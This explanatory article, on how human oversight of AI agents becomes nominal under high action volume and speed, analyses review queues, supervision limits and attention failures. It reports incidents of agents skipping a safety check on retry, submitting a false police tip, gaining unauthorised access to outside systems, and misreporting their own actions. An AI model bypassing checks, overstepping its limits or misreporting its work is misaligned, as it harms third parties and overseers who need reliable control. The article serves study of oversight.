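# When human oversight of AI agents becomes nominal under high action volume and speed

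## What it means for oversight of an AI agent to be nominal

Human oversight of an AI agent is nominal when a person formally can stop the agent's actions but has almost no effect on which ones it carries out. Oversight means watching, approving, correcting or stopping AI systems that act on their own. An AI agent works towards a goal in steps, using tools that act on its surroundings, for example by running commands on a computer, editing files or sending messages. Policymakers and companies now treat human supervision as a main safeguard for such systems, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that the presence of an overseer does not make oversight reliable. The risk is greatest when agents take more actions, and take them faster, than anyone can check.

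### How an agent works and where it stops to ask

Most current agents consist of a language model and the software around it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe how the two work in a loop. The model plans how to make progress on the task. The software, which they call the harness, turns the plan into an action, meaning one use of a tool. The model receives the outcome as new input, and the loop repeats. If an action needs human approval, the harness holds it until someone answers.

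Suppose a developer types "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. (Tests are small programs that check whether other code works as intended.) Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists six steps the agent might take: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again.

How often the agent asks the developer for approval depends on a setting. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It reads and searches without asking. The developer would therefore see about three permission prompts, one for the first test run, one for the edit and one for the second test run. In this arrangement, called per-action approval, each prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one action. Three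 prompts are easy to handle, but the agent may chain dozens of actions in one task, and if a fix fails, it has to edit and test again. Most sessions also no longer start in Manual mode, because recent versions start new interactive sessions in a mode where a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place.

Some requests matter much more than a test run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and it can exist both on the user's machine and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

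### Where a person can step in

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers to identify four forms of oversight: setting controls beforehand, planning together with the agent, watching it in real time, and reviewing its work afterwards. Per-action approval is worth counting as a fifth form, separate from watching, because the agent must wait for the person's answer before it acts. The branch deletion looks different under each of these five forms.

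Limits set before an agent starts work apply even when nobody is watching it. For its coding agent Codex, OpenAI distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what the agent can do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask for approval. An agent whose sandbox has no network access could not have deleted anything on the shared server. That limit would also block legitimate work that needs the network.

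In plan approval, a person accepts or rejects the whole plan before work starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source code until the user accepts. A plan that mentioned deleting branches on the server would have given the user a chance to object. But the user could not have judged the deletion command itself, because it did not yet exist. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error, such as a pattern that matches too many branches.

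Per-action approval shows that command to a person, who can usually allow or refuse it, though some systems offer more options. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon product with two levels, one for simple confirmation and one that returns control to the person so they can change the details before anything runs.

A user who is watching can press Escape to cancel the running action, or type a correction that the agent reads before its next step. In the branch example, this helps only if the user notices the problem while the agent is still listing the branches, because the deletion itself may take only a second.

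Post hoc review means checking actions or results after they have happened. Its value depends on what people can still undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can reverse a bad edit, but these copies do not cover changes to remote systems. Reading the finished code would not reveal damage to those systems either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) treats code and actions as separate things to check because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code.

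People often describe these arrangements as "human in the loop" or "human on the loop", but use both phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose distinguishing them by what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a result without them, and on the loop if the process runs to its end by default but they can step in to change it. A required approval therefore puts the person in the loop, while ten seconds in which to veto an action puts them on the loop, even if the two look nearly the same on screen.

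By this test, permission prompts are in-the-loop oversight, and interrupting the agent is on-the-loop oversight. Baum and Laux also count limits set in advance and later reviews as on-the-loop, although these shape the process and cannot correct an individual decision. Plan approval puts a person in the loop for the task as a whole, but not for each command that follows.

The distinction describes a person's position, not whether that position has any effect. Baum and Laux themselves point out that someone who has to click "approve" every time, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but is not an overseer.

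### Defining nominal oversight by its effect

Comparing the reviewer with software that approves every action request makes the definition more precise. If both are given the same set of requests and the agent executes the same actions either way, the reviewer has had no effect on what the agent did.

Two rates describe the difference. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of safe actions that the reviewer stops. If a share *d* of all requests is dangerous, the reviewer stops this share of the total:

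*d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *f*

Only the first term measures protection, so the number of refusals is a poor substitute for the catch rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, the catch rate is 10% and the false-alarm rate is 1%. The reviewer then stops one dangerous action and about ten safe ones. The log shows about eleven refusals, which might look like careful review, but nine of the ten dangerous actions go ahead.

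The comparison has to follow events to their end, because an agent may reach the same result by another route after a refusal. A person who refuses one command and approves its equivalent a minute later has had no effect. In one of Anthropic's incident examples, an agent's deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check.

Whether oversight is nominal depends on what the reviewer would do across the requests an agent could plausibly make, including rare and dangerous ones. If every request is safe, even the best reviewer produces the same results as automatic approval. Baum and Laux make the related point that a supervisor who watches attentively and never intervenes still matters, because they would have stopped a bad output.

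*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also judges human oversight by its results, calling it effective when it reduces how often harms occur and how severe they are. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) says that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its configuration states.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, start from the reviewer instead. Their term "fictional human oversight" covers arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. That is useful for finding out why oversight fails, but it leaves out a reviewer who has every capacity and does not look. Defining the failure by its effect includes that person, at the price of needing a test. (Whether an arrangement satisfies a law that demands effective oversight is a further question.)

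### What a reviewer needs

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval is "largely formal" unless reviewers have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say that reviewers must also be able to stay attentive, and that they are unlikely to succeed without competence. Together, these sources give five practical conditions: time, information, competence, authority and attention.

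A person doesn't have time to intervene when an action finishes before they can react. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency. Someone in the driver's seat may be supervising, but they can't affect the braking as it happens. They could still influence it beforehand by adjusting how sensitive the brakes are.

A reviewer can have plenty of time to consider a prompt but too little information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains, which the prompt does not show. Of the 290 reports examined in the paper, 31 involved uninformative prompts.

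An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) suggests that better information helps reviewers reject many more unsafe requests. Participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55.0%) with a conventional prompt, but only 29 of 120 (24.2%) with a display organised around the consequences of the action. Most of the improvement came from the added facts, and the data do not settle whether their presentation also helped. Approvals of legitimate requests fell too, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

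A person with strong general skills may still lack the competence to oversee an agent on a particular task. Mitchell and colleagues mention experienced software developers who use an agent to write in a programming language that is new to them. Such a developer can read the whole change without time pressure and still not recognise what is wrong with it.

A reviewer without authority can spot a problem and still be unable to prevent it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases such as a stop button that does not work or a reviewer's decision that nobody in the workplace acts on. The reviewer is just as powerless when an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the power to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to tools and roll back its actions, so that they can do more than approve.

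An overseer can have everything else the job requires and still fail to pay attention. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. They treat this as a flaw in the arrangement, because an ordinary person couldn't do the job however willing they were.

Sterz and colleagues also require that the reviewer want to reduce the risk. With coding agents, the reviewer may not meet this requirement, because the person answering the prompts is usually the one who wants the task finished.

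### Three reviewers who look alike in a log

A log of permission prompts records that someone approved an action, but rarely why. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts, but several kinds of reviewers could have that approval rate.

A reviewer who reads every request may still approve nearly all of them, because most commands in a coding session are routine and safe. Good review of a good agent should therefore produce a high approval rate. This reviewer would have refused the request to delete the shared branches, while one who approves without reading would have let it through. Kasneci and Kasneci warn against confusing these two kinds of reviewer.

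Information beyond the approval rate can help separate them. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined how people review code written by AI agents and found that approvals rose while reviewers wrote 28% fewer comments. That could reflect earned trust, a growing backlog or habit. The study favours habit, on the grounds that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agent would approve more often but inspect just as closely. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive because, as the study acknowledges, people with good reason to trust an agent may also sensibly check it less.

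A third reviewer has deliberately moved to another form of oversight, letting actions run and relying on limits, interruption or checks of the result. This fits Anthropic usage data cited in the Singapore Consensus, which show that experienced users use automatic approval more often and also interrupt more often. The Consensus concludes that oversight changes form rather than disappearing. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more cautious about Anthropic's figures, stressing that experienced users do not intervene much more often than new ones.

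Whether such a move is sound depends on what the new form of oversight can detect. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. They may see the code review as their real check, and it does check for faults in the code, but it does nothing about the deleted branches. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that other users switch prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds per session. Unless something else replaces the prompts, those users are giving up oversight.

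Showing all three reviewers a dangerous request would distinguish the careful reviewer from the careless one. The third may approve the request and still prevent the harm, because the sandbox blocks the command or because they interrupt the agent in time. A test that ends at the approval prompt would give them the same score as the person who never looks, so their test has to continue until it shows what the agent finally does.

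## Calculating whether reviewers can keep up with volume and speed

Reviewers need several conditions to be met, and having enough time is the easiest to check before an AI agent starts work. The person setting up oversight can estimate how many requests will arrive, how long a proper review takes, and how soon an action causes irreversible harm. If proper reviews would take more time than the reviewer has, or would finish only after the harm occurs, oversight will be nominal for at least some actions, however diligent the reviewer is.

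### How long requests wait for a reviewer

The arrival rate is the number of requests that reach the reviewers in an hour. The review time is how long one proper review takes, from opening the request to answering it. Together they give utilisation, the share of the reviewers' time that the work would fill:

utilisation = arrival rate × review time ÷ number of reviewers

Suppose one reviewer receives 48 requests an hour and needs 60 seconds for each. The work fills 48 minutes of every hour, so utilisation is 80%.

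That looks comfortable, but requests arrive irregularly, and a reviewer can't save up quiet minutes for use in busy ones. If nothing arrives for two minutes and then three requests arrive together, two of them have to wait. The less slack the reviewer has, the longer it takes to clear each cluster. In the simplest model of a queue with one reviewer, the average time from a request's arrival to its answer is:

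mean delay = review time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

With reviews averaging 60 seconds, the formula gives these results:

| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Mean delay, including the review | Average number waiting or under review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 48 | 80% | 5 minutes | 4 |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 19 |
| 70 | 117% | grows without end | grows without end |

Going from 48 to 57 requests an hour increases the work by 19% and quadruples the delay. At 70, requests arrive faster than the reviewer can answer them, which some risk classifications call oversight saturation. The backlog then grows by about ten requests an hour, reaching 80 by the end of an eight-hour day.

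Adding a second reviewer to the same queue would bring the mean delay at 70 requests an hour down to about a minute and a half. Sending people fewer requests would also help. Without either change, the reviewer has to average less than about 51 seconds per request (3,600 seconds divided by 70) to keep up. At exactly 51 seconds, the mean delay would still be an hour and 42 minutes because the reviewer would have almost no slack, but at 45 seconds it would fall to six minutes.

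These results depend on several assumptions. Requests arrive at random, independently of one another, at a steady average rate. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so many reviews are short and a few are very long. The reviewer takes requests in order, does nothing else and never takes a break.

The assumption about review times may be too pessimistic. If every review took exactly 60 seconds, the mean delay would be 3 minutes at 48 requests an hour and 10.5 minutes at 57. The other assumptions are mostly too optimistic. An agent may issue several permission prompts in quick succession, which lengthens the queue. Agents can also work through the night. At 48 requests an hour, they would produce 1,152 in 24 hours, while one person working an eight-hour day could review at most 480.

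The model also assumes that requests keep coming however long the queue gets, which is realistic for post hoc review because the agent moves on to its next task without waiting for a reviewer.

### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

In a common form of code review, a developer or agent submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reads them before they become part of the product. The agent can start on something else as soon as it has submitted the request.

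Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, cite a developer who produced a few hundred lines of code a week before using coding agents and between 10,000 and 20,000 after. Another developer described a backlog of pull requests because agents wrote code faster than people reviewed it. Each account comes from one participant in a 2026 study by Lyu and colleagues, *How do practitioners build SE agents?*, so the accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

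The numbers are still useful for estimating how much review time such growth would require. Assume, for illustration, that a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour. Before agents, a developer's weekly output of 300 lines would have taken 45 minutes to review. With agents, 10,000 to 20,000 lines would take 25 to 50 hours, so reviewing one developer's code could be a full-time job. Not every line needs the same scrutiny, but review would have to be many times faster to fit into the time people have.

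Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours reviewing code, or four to six hours of a 40-hour week, according to *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), which credits the figure to a study of code review at Google by Sadowski and colleagues. At the assumed reading speed, reviewing that one developer's output would take up the normal review time of roughly four to twelve colleagues. Monperrus also reports that developers often wait more than 24 hours for useful feedback on a pull request. The wait is much longer than the review itself because reviewers have other work, which the simple queue model leaves out.

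Monperrus argues that if people must review all agent-written code, the review queue will limit how fast an organisation can deliver software, and time pressure will reduce review to a formality. The position paper offers no new data. It describes the bottleneck as growing in proportion to the productivity gain, but the queue model suggests that a team with plenty of spare review time may hardly notice its first agents, then see delays rise steeply after adding only a few more.

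Monperrus concludes from this that other agents should review most code, leaving people the high-risk changes. But the arithmetic shows only that people can't read everything, which is equally a reason to produce less code or to choose more carefully what people read.

Ferris and Bonilla describe someone who had to make that choice from the start. She ran a healthcare platform that agents had built, and she had no formal training in software engineering, so she could not realistically read all the code. Instead, she approved the proposed approach before the agents wrote anything, tried out the changes on a private copy of the platform, and decided which ones went live. She had far fewer decisions to make than in a line-by-line review, but her checks had gaps, because trying out a page could not show her whether a backup would work. The study does not establish that her method led to fewer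 defects.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Under per-action approval, an agent waiting for an answer can't issue another request, so the queue can never be longer than the number of agents. An overloaded reviewer shows up as idle agents, and it makes more sense to ask how many agents a person can keep working.

Researchers in human-robot interaction call this number fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich, calculates it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with the robot.

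fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

For an agent that asks permission, neglect time is roughly the interval between one answer and the next prompt. If an agent works alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, fan-out is 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6, because the person can attend to five other agents before the first one needs attention again.

Six agents would take up all of that person's time. Each agent makes one request per twelve-minute cycle, so together they make 30 requests an hour, which take 60 minutes to handle at two minutes each. Fan-out is the number of agents at which utilisation reaches 100%. It is an upper limit, and a person will usually manage fewer agents for two reasons.

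One reason is that switching between agents takes time, because a reviewer has to recall what the next agent was doing and why before judging its request. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising fleets of drones, counts this time as part of the interaction. Operators needed about 38 seconds to take manual control of a drone, including five to understand the situation. Understanding an agent's situation halfway through a complicated task might take much longer. If recovering the context adds one minute to each two-minute interaction, fan-out in the example drops from 6 to 4.3.

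The other reason is that agents don't take turns. When two ask at once, one has to wait, and the formula leaves out that wait. Suppose the working and interaction times in the six-agent example vary randomly, as in the queue model, but keep the same averages. Requests would then wait almost three minutes on average before the person looked at them. The group would get through about 24 interactions an hour instead of 30, the output of fewer than five perfectly scheduled agents. The person would still be idle about a fifth of the time, because sometimes all six agents would be working at once.

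Experiments with robots have found quite different limits for different tasks. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in user studies by Olsen and Wood, the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight. It also reports tasks with no such plateau. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could make its own plans and 1.66 for one that could not.

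That experiment also measured the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which gives a practical way to estimate fan-out. By the formula above, fan-out is one divided by that share, so a fan-out of 2.30 means that one robot takes up about 43% of the person's time, and 1.66 means about 60%. Someone setting up oversight could measure what share of a reviewer's time one AI agent takes up during a normal working day and do the same calculation. The result would be more reliable than a number taken from drones or rescue robots.

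A person can supervise fewer agents when the agents work faster. If a new model does in five minutes what used to take ten, and each interaction still takes two minutes, fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5, even though each agent gets more done.

The analogy with robots is also imperfect because a robot's neglect time ends when its performance gets worse, whereas an agent's ends when it asks for permission. In this calculation, an agent that goes wrong without triggering a prompt therefore appears to need no attention.

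### How quickly a person has to intervene

Under per-action approval, a slow reviewer only delays the work. When actions go ahead without approval, a person can prevent the harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the action is irreversible

Time in a queue counts towards the time to notice, so high volume can make an otherwise adequate reviewer too slow. Suppose each action runs automatically unless a reviewer vetoes it within ten minutes. Under the assumptions of the one-reviewer queue, about 14% of actions would run before the reviewer finished reviewing them at 48 requests an hour, and about 61% would at 57 an hour. If dangerous actions are as likely to be reviewed late as any others, even a reviewer who never made a mistake could catch at most 39% of them at the higher rate.

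#### Knight Capital

A failure at the US stockbroker Knight Capital shows how each part of the response can take too long. The system was a conventional program that sent orders to stock exchanges, not an AI agent, but people had the same problem of stopping it in time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

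In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that ran this program, but a technician missed one of the eight. Obsolete code on that server became active on 1 August. It kept sending orders to the market without counting how many shares Knight had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, an average of almost 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million.

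Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the error. Staff had almost an hour and a half to notice the problem before the market opened at 9:30, about twice as long as the failure lasted. But Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once the market opened, senior staff saw unusually large holdings building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Knight's main monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and its reports became late and inaccurate under heavy trading.

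By the end, Knight had unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. If these had built up evenly, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second and passed the account's limit within the first second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to enforce it.

Deciding what to do took longer still. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. They also had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so the technology team tried to find the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers began to make the same error.

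Each trade became irreversible within moments, but a quicker response could still have limited the loss because most of the trades had not happened yet when staff first saw the problem. If the trades occurred at a steady rate, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have prevented almost 90% of them. Only an automatic control, however, could have kept the loss close to the $2 million limit. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. The firm agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying most of the findings (SEC, 2013).

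#### The false police tip

At Knight, people saw the problem quickly but took too long to stop it. In a more recent case, Anthropic did not notice the problem for more than two months. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including one on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders.

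ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On the police site, the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

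The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The time Anthropic had to act depends on which harm it was trying to prevent. To prevent the submission, someone would have had to step in before the model sent the form, which probably left seconds at most. To keep detectives from wasting time on a false lead, Anthropic could have warned the police afterwards, perhaps within hours or days. Seventy-two days was probably too late for either. The tip did not harm the investigation because it was marked as spam and never reached detectives. The police did not explain why it was marked as spam, so it would be unwise to rely on this happening again.

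Anthropic responded by changing its testing more than by trying to get people to notice problems sooner. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

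#### When there is too much to search

Faster detection is hard when there are many records to search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). It relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts, and the agent missed a set of relevant ones. Anthropic did not find the fourth case, which dated from January, until August.

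The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. If people had spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million, the work would have taken about 153,000 hours, or 85 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. The wider search found no further cases as serious as the first four.

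### Why enough time does not mean good review

All these calculations treat every review as equally good. They show how many dangerous actions a reviewer could look at in time, but the overall catch rate also depends on how many of those the reviewer recognises:

overall catch rate = share of dangerous actions reviewed in time × catch rate within those reviews

In the example with a ten-minute veto and 57 requests an hour, the reviewer finishes 39% of reviews in time. If they recognise 90% of the dangerous actions in those reviews, the overall catch rate is about 35%. The queue model can be used to calculate the 39%, but not the 90%.

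The formulas give a higher capacity when reviewers rush, even if they review badly. A person who approves every request after two seconds could handle 70 an hour with a utilisation of about 4% and almost no queue. If interactions in the fan-out example took ten seconds instead of two minutes, one person could apparently supervise 61 agents.

Usage logs are a poor source for the review time because reviewers who fall behind may hurry, which makes them look in the log as if they are keeping up. A better estimate comes from timing careful reviews of realistic requests when nobody is waiting for an answer. Even that estimate holds only if a reviewer examines the two-hundredth request as closely as the first, and attention tends to decline well before then.

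## Finding out why reviewers stop checking

A reviewer who has enough time for every request may still approve some without checking them properly. This can have several causes, which need different responses. A break helps a tired reviewer, but not one whose approval prompts leave out what a command will do. Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of work, such as running chemical plants and reading medical scans, because studies of people overseeing AI agents are recent and mostly small.

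### What reviewers can see

It helps to check whether careful reading can reveal a dangerous action before looking for a fault in the reviewer's attention. If it can't, a reviewer who stops reading gives up little protection.

The 290 public reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* date from February 2024 to March 2026 and concern coding agents that misused their access to files. In 158 of them someone had suffered confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. User review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without being asked. The 31 cases of uninformative prompts mentioned earlier also belong to the 105. (A few reports fall into both groups.)

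The researchers conclude that too many uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything. That is plausible, but a user's report of lost files is weak evidence of why they had switched the prompts off. The counts also can't show how risky it is to switch them off, because few people report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

One prompt reproduced in the study shows how little information a reviewer may get. A user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex responded with a dense one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The prompt showed only the script, with no explanation that it would change a single word. It also included an option to stop asking for approval of the script's editing command, which can rewrite other files just as easily.

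A team can check for this cause by giving the prompt to a competent colleague who has plenty of time and no stake in the task. If the colleague can't tell whether the action is safe, the problem lies in the prompt, and more training or breaks for the reviewer would not solve it.

Records of what an agent has already done are patchy too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information available by the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed records of their actions and the model's visible reasoning. Six showed summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool use. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. For many agents sold to businesses, the researchers could not establish whether customers could monitor individual runs. They did not test the products, so some may offer more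 than their documentation describes.

A detailed record can still mislead. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that an agent gave a wrong reason for its own action in about 10% of cases, and said it sounded confident every time. The filesystem study's figures are worse, though they come only from cases that had gone wrong or from demonstrated attacks. Where the report recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred.

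### Habituation to prompts

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening and rarely matters. After a developer has approved thirty requests to run tests, the familiar look of the prompt may be enough to make them approve the thirty-first, even if its command deletes a database. People who write about AI agents usually call this decline in scrutiny "approval fatigue", although the person need not be tired.

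Mitchell and colleagues explain this with dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick, automatic judgement from slow, deliberate reasoning. Routine decisions favour quick judgement, and people do not easily switch to slow reasoning mid-task. A permission prompt requires reviewers to make that switch at a moment they did not choose.

The most useful sign is that review time stops depending on content. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for review times that don't rise when the actions become more complicated. The second pattern is more informative, because reviewers also get faster at routine requests as their skill improves. If habituation is the cause, changing how the prompt looks should also restore some attention for a while.

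Requiring people to respond does not ensure that they check what they are responding to. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants, describes the old practice of making operators keep a log so that they would pay attention to a steady process. This often failed because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" on an AI agent's action takes even less thought.

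There is less direct evidence of habituation to agents' permission prompts than the popularity of the term suggests. Mitchell and colleagues support approval fatigue by citing an Anthropic engineering post, a working paper, an anonymously written online encyclopedia of coding patterns, and a 2013 study of boredom among drone supervisors. The code review study described earlier is consistent with habituation but does not prove it.

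### Attention that fades over time

People watching for something that seldom happens get worse at noticing it over time. Psychologists call the ability to keep watch vigilance, and they have studied its decline since the 1940s. In the best-known task, devised by Norman Mackworth, people watched a pointer step round a blank dial and reported the occasional double step. Bainbridge concludes from such studies that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention to a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.

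She concludes that nobody can monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But an operator is unlikely to notice when the alarm itself stops working, because people also stop checking equipment that has run acceptably for a long time.

Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies most directly to someone who watches an agent's output scroll past and has nothing to do unless it goes wrong. Permission prompts are different because each one requires a response. Reviewers can also become habituated to prompts within ten minutes, so the limit shouldn't be treated as a safe length for an approval session.

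Most of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative while it worked, and the rest only glanced at it. They noticed trouble from cues such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect that the developers rarely watched because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Fading vigilance may therefore explain little about how these developers missed errors, but much more about how someone overseeing agents that run for hours would miss them.

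If declining vigilance is the problem, reviewers miss more the longer they work without a break, and miss less after a rest. Habituation depends instead on how many similar prompts they have seen. Comparing the same reviewers on similar requests early and late in a session, and again after a break, would help separate the two causes.

### Why reviewers miss rare dangers

People miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005) asked people to find tools in images cluttered with other objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments suggest that some misses like these are hasty answers, which people correct if they get the chance.

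The effect also appears among experts doing real work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer, they missed only 12%. Harder cases can't explain the difference, because the scans were the same.

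How often reviewers miss a danger may depend on how rare that kind of danger is, as well as how rare dangers are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on players of an airport-screening game who had to look for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, someone reviewing an agent's actions might reliably notice a danger they have seen before, such as a command that deletes a folder, but overlook a new one, such as an installation script that copies a password.

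Rarity does not always lead to more misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment in which even novices missed rare targets no more often than common ones. The paper suggests that the task may have been fairly easy. If so, rarity should increase misses most when dangerous requests look like safe ones.

#### How rarity changes the best decision

Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence, offers one explanation. The reviewer forms an impression of how dangerous each request is. Dangerous requests seem more dangerous on average, but some safe commands look alarming and some dangerous ones look routine. The reviewer sets a threshold and stops every request that seems more dangerous than that.

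The theory separates sensitivity from threshold, which a catch rate combines. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell dangerous requests from safe ones. It is written *d*′ ("d-prime") and is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions the two groups make on the reviewer. (It is unrelated to *d*, the share of requests that are dangerous.) The threshold, often called the criterion, is how strong an impression the reviewer requires before stopping an action.

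At a *d*′ of 0 the reviewer can't distinguish the groups at all. At a *d*′ of 2, a typical dangerous request looks worse than about 98% of safe ones, which is quite good discrimination. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the average safe request scores 0, a threshold *x* gives:

catch rate = 1 − Φ(*x* − *d*′)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*x*)

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a reviewer with a fixed sensitivity can catch more of the dangerous actions only by stopping more of the safe ones.

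Suppose that one action in 500 is dangerous, that missing a dangerous action costs 50 times as much as stopping a safe one, and that *d*′ is 2. For every dangerous request there are 499 safe ones. To keep the total cost as low as possible, the reviewer should stop a request only if its impression is at least this many times likelier to come from a dangerous request than from a safe one:

(499 ÷ 1) × (1 ÷ 50) = 9.98

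The ratio of those two likelihoods at a point *x* is exp(*d*′*x* − *d*′² ÷ 2). Setting it equal to 9.98 and solving for *x* gives the best threshold:

*x* = ln(9.98) ÷ 2 + 2 ÷ 2 = 2.15

The average dangerous request scores 2, just below that threshold, so more than half of dangerous requests get through. The catch rate is 1 − Φ(0.15), or about 44%, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(2.15), or about 1.6%.

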